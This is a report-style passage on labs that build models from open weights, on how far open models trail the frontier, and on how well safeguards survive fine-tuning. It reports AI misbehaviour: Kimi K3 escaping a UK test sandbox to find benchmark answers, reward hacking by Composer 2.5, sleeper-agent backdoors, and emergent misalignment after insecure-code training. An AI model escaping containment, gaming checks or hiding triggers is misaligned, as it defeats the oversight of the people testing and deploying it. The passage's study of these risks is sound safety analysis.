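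Experts also compared Thomson with five OpenAI and Anthropic models in more than 3,000 conversations, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They preferred Thomson's answer in 53% to 62% of cases, depending on the model it was compared with, and the other answer in about 30%. The setup favoured Thomson, which could search licensed legal and news databases while the others searched the open web. The results were much closer on general questions. Thomson currently handles one document-review feature in the company's legal assistant, which still uses outside frontier models for other tasks, according to SiliconANGLE.

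### Labs that trained their own base

Thinking Machines began by helping others modify open models. Its Tinker service spreads a customer's fine-tuning job across many chips. In December 2025, the company opened Tinker to everyone and added Kimi K2 to the models it could train (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Seven months later, the company released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters.

Inkling had its own pretraining, but according to Raschka, Thinking Machines started its post-training on demonstrations that Kimi K2.5 and other open models had written. Reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, took up most of the post-training compute. (Harvey ran a little over 10,000 attempts in each pass through its training set.) A lab can therefore use open models as a source of training data even when it doesn't build on their weights, and this may be common. Hugging Face counted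 Inkling among the large American models that build on Chinese ones or use material from Chinese labs, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company openly said Inkling was not the strongest model available. The company emphasised how easily customers could adapt the model, which fits its business of selling adaptation.

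Reflection AI took longer. Its early coding agent, Asimov, ran on other companies' models, and it missed its target of releasing its own model in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI. It released Beam, a text-only model with 501 billion parameters, in October. By then Reflection had a valuation of $25 billion and agreements for more than $7 billion of computing, according to Turing Post.

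FutureSearch recorded that Reflection's Beam scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index on 26 November, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 or 47. A lab that had simply downloaded Moonshot's weights would have been far ahead of Reflection that day. It's early to judge Reflection, though, because the SpaceX data centre it rents from only became available to it in June, and FutureSearch cites a report that a larger model will follow in early 2027.

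Even a very rich company may start some way behind the frontier when it begins training its own models, as Microsoft's results show. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that its MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model. On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 52.8%. Grok 4.5 scored about 12 points higher a month later and Fable 5 nearly 28, although testers may have set up the test differently.

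| Lab | Starting point | What the lab added | Result | Own pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining and a very large amount of reinforcement learning | Composer 2.5 came within two points of the best closed models on Cursor's benchmark | Yes, with SpaceXAI; Grok 4.5 ranked fourth overall |
| Harvey | Kimi K3 | Reinforcement learning on about 1,750 legal tasks | Passed 19.7% of held-out legal tasks, against 10.8% for K3 | No |
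| Thomson Reuters | Qwen3.5-397B | New values, continued pretraining, preference training and reinforcement learning | Averaged 78.5%, against 73.0% for Qwen | No |
| Thinking Machines | Its own base, with demonstrations from open models | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Behind the strongest models, by its own account | Yes, from its first model |
| Reflection AI | Other companies' models, for its Asimov agent | Beam, a separate model | Scored 18, against 46 or 47 for the best open model | Yes |
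| Microsoft | Its own base | Reinforcement learning, with safety training built in | Competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, by its own tests | Yes |

### How far open weights trail the frontier

A lab that downloads the best open model begins with whatever lag that model has. To measure the lag on a given day, take the best open model's score and find the first date on which a closed model on public sale scored at least as well:

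lag = today's date − date when a closed model first reached that score

By the measure in Raschka's December comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops.

Release-day figures therefore understate how far behind open models usually are. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 27 July. If it remained the best open model until K3.1 Pro arrived 100 days later, its lag would have grown to 195 days. The average lag over those 100 days would have been about 145 days, or nearly five months, even though the two release-day figures are 95 and 64 days. This might explain part of the difference between Raschka's release-day figures and Epoch AI's average of about four months,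 though the two also use different indexes.

Moonshot gained on the closed labs between the two Kimi releases, covering 131 days of frontier progress in 100 days. One interval is not enough to establish a trend, especially since Amazon's Ergo came out much further behind the frontier.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, no model since GPT-4 has led the field for much more than three months. If an open model is four months behind, the lead will therefore usually have changed at least once in that time. Recent measurements don't really support the view, which Chen and colleagues describe as increasingly common, that the gap between open models and the frontier has collapsed from several months to much less.

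#### What can distort the figure

A combined index is useful because the lag varies widely from test to test. In Thomson Reuters' tests, Kimi K3 had the best coding score of the ten models compared, more than nine points above Opus 4.8. On general agent work, it scored 61.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. Someone who looked only at coding, or at Artificial Analysis's legal results, would conclude that K3 had no lag. Easy tests can also hide a lag. Once most models score above 90%, as they did in mathematics, an open model can match the score of a stronger closed one.

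A model's lag behind the frontier has to be measured with scores from the same version of an index. Artificial Analysis seems to have recalibrated its index between July, when Grok 4.5 scored 54, and November, when K3.1 Pro scored 46 or 47, so those scores cannot be compared.

The usual calculation of the lag between open and closed models starts from the closed model's release, so it leaves out any time the lab used the model before then. If a lab used its new model for two months before release, a lag of 95 days by the usual method would be about 155 days when counted from the lab's first use. Open developers also finish their models some time before publishing them, so part of this difference cancels out when comparing Moonshot with OpenAI. The full difference applies to a new lab, because it can only start once the weights are published.

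Weights can also arrive later than the announcement. Reflection announced Beam on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October, so dating the release by the announcement would understate the lag by 11 days.

The new lab then needs time for its own work. Thomson Reuters took three months to go from its first experiment with Qwen3.5-397B to a finished model. Chen and colleagues describe the Qwen model as roughly level with the frontier of November 2025 and say their training gained up to seven months of progress on a wide range of tasks. If so, further training can make up much of the lag in the areas a lab cares about, although the closed models kept improving during those three months.

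#### One lab holds the lead

Open models lag the frontier by so little mainly because of Moonshot. On 26 November, the next-best open model on Artificial Analysis's index was Tencent's Hy4 with 35 points, at least 11 behind Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, according to FutureSearch. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 32 or 33. A lab therefore starts from a much weaker position if it cannot use Moonshot's models because of the licence or political pressure of the kind behind the House investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. Based on Raschka's figure for Ergo, a lab starting from an American model would have been nearly twice as far behind the frontier at the start of December as one starting from K3.1 Pro.

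### Whether labs outgrow a borrowed base

These six companies are not a random sample, because businesses publicise custom models that work and have little reason to announce that one performed worse than a model they could have rented. Harvey's abandoned legal model is a rare exception. Thomson Reuters must have learned a lot from the base models it discarded, but its headline results concern the one it kept. These cases therefore show that a specialised product built on open weights can succeed, but they give almost no indication of how often such attempts fail.

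The record probably also misses some successful products built on derivative models, because companies don't always name the base model. Cursor never said what Composer 1 started from, and others revealed Composer 2's base.

Subject to those limits, labs that want general-purpose models seem to move to their own pretraining. Cursor did so when it wanted a model for more than programming. Reflection went from running an agent on other companies' models to building its own model, Beam, and Thinking Machines went from tuning open models to making one. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which mainly sell professional services, still use base models made by others and keep replacing them.

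Thomson is so far rather weak evidence that a lab can start from open weights and build a general model close to the frontier. Its developers call it a general-purpose frontier model and argue that most institutions do not need to pretrain. By their own average, it comes close to Opus 4.8. However, it got worse at coding, and Thomson Reuters still sends some of its customers' work to outside frontier models. The developers deliberately did not target coding, so more effort might have fixed the decline.

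Money could also explain the pattern. Cursor trained from scratch only after SpaceX had offered it a vast supply of chips, and Reflection had billions of dollars' worth of computing on order before Beam appeared. These labs may have changed course because building on another lab's model was limiting them, or because they had always wanted to train their own and could finally afford it. A lab that had billions of dollars to spend, aimed at the general frontier and kept building on downloaded weights would help separate the two explanations, but none of the six has tried this. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a lab will catch up, as Reflection and Microsoft show.

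## Safety experiments on modified open-weight models

Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters further trained models from other developers to change their behavior. This training can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests, even if the lab doesn't intend it. Researchers have therefore tested how much of the original developer's safety work remains after someone else modifies the weights.

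### Which safeguards come with the download

A company that hosts its own model can screen requests and answers with classifiers (usually smaller models), have staff watch for misuse, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. It can also withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after people outside the company found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not withdraw it.

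None of this protection comes with the weights. An upstream developer can publish a classifier alongside its model, but anyone can run the model without it. A downloaded model has only the safeguards it got from training, mainly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests and, if the developer filtered the training data, some gaps in its knowledge. A lab that starts from a true base checkpoint gets a model that refuses few requests.

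### How long trained refusals last

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instructions made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that standard evaluations often miss such damage. For example, a lab that trained a model on contracts and then tested only its legal work would be unlikely to notice that its refusals had weakened.

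Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that resist tampering. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, meaning training intended to bring the dangerous behaviour back. When other teams test them, the best hold for only several hundred steps (adjustments of the weights), according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even a safeguard that held for thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

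Modified models already in circulation seem to have very little protection left. A pilot test published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on the models tested.

### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns dangerous information, refusals aren't needed to keep that information from users. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about weapons-relevant biology but be otherwise normal.

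Their filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and flagged those that contained at least two. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those for a final training phase on selected text. The more careful version used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

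Measuring what the models didn't know was surprisingly hard because the usual test gives four possible answers to each question, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. It also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities showed no decline.

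The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. A downstream lab that adapts a filtered model to an unrelated task can therefore probably keep this protection without extra work.

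Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could answer well. An agent with web search might find such passages by itself, though the researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could too, so the model might not add much. Circuit breaking helped stop models from using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. The team also tried training models on false biology, but found no convincing benefit, and the training often raised the models' scores.

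Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues also cite cases where filtering out narrow scientific topics did not give lasting protection.

#### Finer filters and active suppression

A mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam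 questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

This doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much compute. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much training text it takes to restore it, again using medicine. They compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, and with their own method, which filters out documents and also, at regular intervals during pretraining, trains the model to get worse at predicting some of the medical documents that were filtered out. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to make each model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one.

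| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and later unlearning | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering did, and the advantage grew with model size. But restoring it still took only 2.09 million tokens of training. At the H100 speed used earlier for Kimi K2.5, that would take a single chip about 40 seconds, compared with two seconds after document filtering alone. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

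Protein models show a similar pattern. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored the viral-protein ability that filtering had removed, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Larger models learned faster but had more to recover, so they needed more tokens overall.

O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's recovered after 100,000, but the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text. Much of that prediction depends on vocabulary and style, which a model can probably pick up far faster than facts. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also much larger. Still, the gap is a good reason not to quote either number as a general measure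 of how long data filtering lasts.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used a form of data filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

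Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and Kimi K3 33.3%. So the new training had added 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain.

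The cuts left K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, which scored 85.7% on the same test. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

I suspect the effect was small partly because the cuts came late. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so a model that is good at finding bugs will find some that an attacker could use. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending software.

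An outside test on 8 December suggests that a lot of hacking ability remained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June under tight controls. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the institute didn't need to modify it. The networks had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies.

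TechInformed reported that British and American agencies had already judged the older Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it initial access. K3 solved only a third of Moonshot's test, so the 81% score is concerning.

### What a well-funded lab could add back

A funded lab could easily afford the computing needed to restore filtered knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the hostile fine-tuning used about 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. The same share of Kimi K2.5's training would be about 17 billion tokens, and fine-tuning on that many would cost roughly $7,400 at the October H100 price. Nobody knows whether resistance to fine-tuning grows in proportion to the size of the original training run, but even if a hundred times as many tokens were needed, the cost would be under $1 million.

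Suitable data may be harder to get than chips, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. It is probably a minor obstacle for hacking, because public code and descriptions of old flaws are plentiful. A company making a coding assistant also has good reason to train on them, since customers want secure programs. Practical laboratory skill is likely to be harder to restore, because much of it is never written down.

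A lab could also restore filtered knowledge without bad intentions. Someone building a research assistant for virologists would want the model to know much of what a biosecurity filter removes. The assistant might be a good product, and safe enough if the lab checked who used it. But its weights would no longer have the protection that the upstream developer described.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

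Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained private versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. A new lab that starts from open weights has roughly the same resources and limits, without the malicious intent.

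After the model was modified, its refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it always refused. The modified version scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts, about 20%, so testing only the released model would have missed this ability.

The modified model's other results were less alarming. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on only one of the company's biology tests, by a single point. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a DeepSeek R1 model with web access. Extra training made little difference to hacking ability, and every model failed the tests on simulated networks unless it received hints.

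OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This test was much more useful than counting refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported anything like it before release. But the test had important gaps. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. The researchers found no clear effect from the halving when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount. They did not train gpt-oss on the documents that had been filtered out, though they acknowledge that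 doing so might have made it more capable.

The assumed budget was also lower than what some downstream labs now spend. Cursor spent an estimated $40 million on Composer 2, at least four times any seven-figure budget. Cursor was trying to improve the model's programming ability, but Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless training can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product.

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because it added little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warn that several releases could each add little by this comparison but together bring open models to a dangerous level of capability. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with models already on the market has the same weakness.

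### Traits a lab inherits or creates by accident

A base model can also pass on problems unrelated to misuse, such as political bias, which is one of the easier ones to find. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A lab that tested a derivative only in English could easily miss the censorship. Labs can correct such a bias once they know about it, as Thomson Reuters did with the political leanings of its Qwen base model.

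Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The experiment was artificial and doesn't suggest that any popular open-weight model has such a hidden trigger, or backdoor. But a lab that cannot see its base model's training data would struggle to rule one out. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many organisations, each of which could introduce harmful behaviour, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible.

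A base model may also have learned to cheat. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment in Britain by exploiting a configuration mistake that let it reach the internet, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). It was looking for a benchmark's answers, Constantin writes. The incident caused no direct harm. Harvey's legal model, Tenet, still contains K3's original weights. Harvey would have to test whether Tenet tends to take similar shortcuts, because a model could do so and still get good legal scores.

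Downstream training can also create bad behaviour that the base model didn't have. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect also appeared in an open-weight Qwen coding model. It did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, so the apparent intention behind the examples mattered as well as the code. Labs are more likely to include such data by accident than on purpose, because a large collection of code can easily contain many bad examples.

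Cursor found reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, in an actual product, Composer 2.5. The model recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file, and it once decompiled Java code into readable form to reconstruct another company's programming interface. According to Cursor, the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved.

This behaviour was clever, and a programmer might sometimes want it. It becomes a safety problem if the model learns more generally that passing the check matters more than following the instructions. In its post, Cursor doesn't say how often the model cheated or how much of the cheating remained in the finished model. Evaluating Kimi K2.5 couldn't have answered either question, because the behaviour appeared during Cursor's own training.

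A safety evaluation of the original model therefore doesn't carry over to a derivative, which has to be tested separately. The derivative may have weaker refusals, knowledge that the original developer had filtered out, or behaviors that the original never had. It may also be safer than the original.

### Can downstream labs do the testing themselves?

The lab that modifies a model is the obvious one to test it, because it knows what it changed and who its customers are. If it hosts the model itself, it can also put back the safeguards that didn't come with the download, such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans. Cursor, for example, caught Composer 2.5's cheating with its own monitoring tools.

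Open weights make some of this work easier. A lab can examine the model's internals and compare it directly with its predecessor, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do. The lab can also retrain the model to refuse requests. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

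Worst-case tests are hard for smaller labs to afford. One with a budget in the millions would cost more than twice as much as Thomson Reuters' final training run. Running the same safety tests before and after each stage of training would be much cheaper and would probably catch most damage to a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. It would be less likely to find a hidden trigger or unexpected behavior, because testers have to think to look for those.

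Labs also lack an agreed standard for what to test. Casper and colleagues note that the available tools cover only some of the ways people modify models, and that results can depend heavily on the settings. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A company selling a coding assistant will naturally test coding first. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5 reports the model's benchmark results and describes the cheating, but includes no tests of whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

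Safeguards around a hosted product protect only that product. If a lab also publishes its model's weights, as many do, the next lab to download them gets a model without those safeguards and has to repeat the safety tests after its own training.

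## Field evidence on misuse, tracking and outside scrutiny

About 200 new derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models appear on Hugging Face every day. The site's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama had. The total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which roughly matches the daily rate.

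Few of these come from new labs. The count includes quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller machine, and files converted for a particular chip. Software agents also publish on the site, and in September they created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds.

Most published models also have almost no users. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Where the model's size is known, 83% of downloads are of models with fewer than a billion parameters and only 1% are of models with more than 100 billion, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Large derivatives like Cursor's or Harvey's are therefore a tiny part of the public figures. However, most of the large models that American companies published in the first seven months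 of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones.

Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned only to remove safeguards, and cite others built for malicious tasks. The figure is good evidence that removing refusals is easy and popular, but much weaker evidence of harm, because novelists and security researchers also want models that refuse less.

### What the counts miss

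The biggest gap in tracking is private derivatives. Cursor never published Composer 2's weights, so no count of public repositories includes it. Hugging Face also relies largely on uploaders to name the model they started from, and a derivative isn't linked to its base model if the uploader leaves that field blank.

Alibaba's own figure for August, reported by Fortune (2026), was more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's. Alibaba benefits from a high number and may have used a broader definition. Neither organisation can count models that people download and modify on their own servers without disclosing it, which is why Stanford HAI considers adoption of open models inherently hard to measure.

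Downloads are no better as a measure of use. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, and a bank can download a model once and run it for years. Lambert and Brand (2026) get a fuller picture by focusing on about 1,500 main models and combining downloads and derivatives with each model's share of hosted use. Their method still cannot measure use on a company's own servers.

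### The House committees' inquiry

Congressional committees can ask companies for records that researchers can't get. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

In April the committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and in July they added DoorDash, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). All three provided documents and briefed staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

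Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and deployed 25 model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months to replace, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. For Anysphere, the committees cited Composer 2, which was already publicly known to be built on a Moonshot model.

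The committees concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one, so nobody could have found their use in sales records. As evidence of wide use, the committees cite Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, which has the usual problems of download figures. They also describe the three companies as illustrations, so the cases aren't evidence of what proportion of American companies use such models.

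The inquiry had clear political aims. Both chairmen are Republicans, and their press release announcing the results, which the Select Committee published as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. Their twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). In September, The Star reported that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

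This doesn't make the companies' answers less credible, but it matters for the conclusions the committees drew from them. DoorDash's ability to switch away from most of its models is evidence against the Huawei comparison, since replacing a file is much easier than replacing a phone mast. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The tracking problem also has little to do with China, because if DoorDash had downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss instead, its use would have been just as hard to track.

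### Behaviour that ordinary tests may miss

The committees also found that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that standard evaluations may miss. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cite independent research in which some of these models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment in which its researchers ran DeepSeek-R1's weights themselves and gave the model coding tasks with and without politically sensitive details. Without those details, about 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the request described an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this because it would be unlikely to mention Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the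 behaviour was more likely a side effect of political training than something DeepSeek had planted. Such a side effect would be similar to the broad misbehaviour that Jan Betley and colleagues produced by training a model on insecure code.

CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it is not neutral in a contest with China, but others can try to repeat its tests.

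For evidence on hacking, the committees rely partly on an American frontier developer that competes with the companies it assessed. The developer reported in September that Zhipu AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The British test in which Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 is more independent and supports a similar conclusion.

Hidden triggers are the hardest case for testers, who would have to guess them. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, cited studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant one in a model. The worry about Chinese models is therefore reasonable, but it applies to American models too.

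### Model cards and use policies

A downstream lab looking into such risks will probably start with the model card, the documentation page that comes with a model. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 popular models in their sample for words linked to generative AI risks, using categories from NIST, the US standards agency.

| What the model's documentation contained | Models out of 500 |
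|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| A section or field about safety | 376 |
| Any word about information security | 288 |
| Any word about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | 256 |
| Any word about harmful bias | 183 |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 |

How much a model's card covered depended on the developer and had almost no relation to the model's popularity. Meta's and Google's cards used many of the safety terms, while Qwen's used few, although Qwen is the most widely modified model family.

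Counting words is a crude method. A card can include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing a single test, and Chae and colleagues found that such general disclaimers were common. A developer may also publish a thorough safety report elsewhere, which a search of the card would miss. The counts are therefore a better measure of what a downstream lab will find easily than of how carefully the developer tested.

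The model cards rarely explain which other models influenced the released model, for example by generating its training data or grading its answers. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem. If a lab's new model refuses a request in an odd way, the lab can't tell whether the behavior came from the upstream developer or from a third company's model.

Use policies bind downstream labs only weakly. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it, so a lab can download the weights without seeing it. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce linked terms unless the user had notice of them. In 2014, for example, a federal appeals court refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms linked at the bottom of the company's web pages. A developer that writes the policy into the licence, as Meta does for Llama, has a stronger case.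 But open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, so it is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights.

### Testing where a model came from

If a lab doesn't disclose its base model, outsiders can sometimes identify it. Their success depends mainly on whether they have the weights.

Training from scratch starts from random weights, so two labs that train separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they use the same design and similar data. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually changes them only a little, so a derivative remains measurably close to its parent. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford based a statistical test on this difference in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025).

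The test uses the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two models are unrelated, neuron 500 in one has no special connection to neuron 500 in the other, and shuffling one model's neurons shouldn't make the pair any less alike. If one model came from the other, the original order will match far better than the shuffled ones. Suppose a tester makes 99 shuffled copies and the original order gives the closest match. For unrelated models, the chance of this is:

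p = 1 / (99 + 1) = 1%

In a stricter test with more models, Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could shuffle its neurons without changing its answers, so the team designed a second test that first matches neurons by how they respond to text. This test still worked when the team retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the first, it does not give an exact probability.

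Tests of this kind would probably settle most disputes about published weights, but they can't be used on a product like Composer, because outsiders see only its answers.

A model's answers about its own origin are poor evidence. When DeepSeek V3 came out, its answers sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, probably because its training text contained many of ChatGPT's answers. A better test compares a model's answers with those of its suspected base model on many prompts and checks whether the two agree more often than unrelated models do. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues tried this in 2025 on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derivatives.

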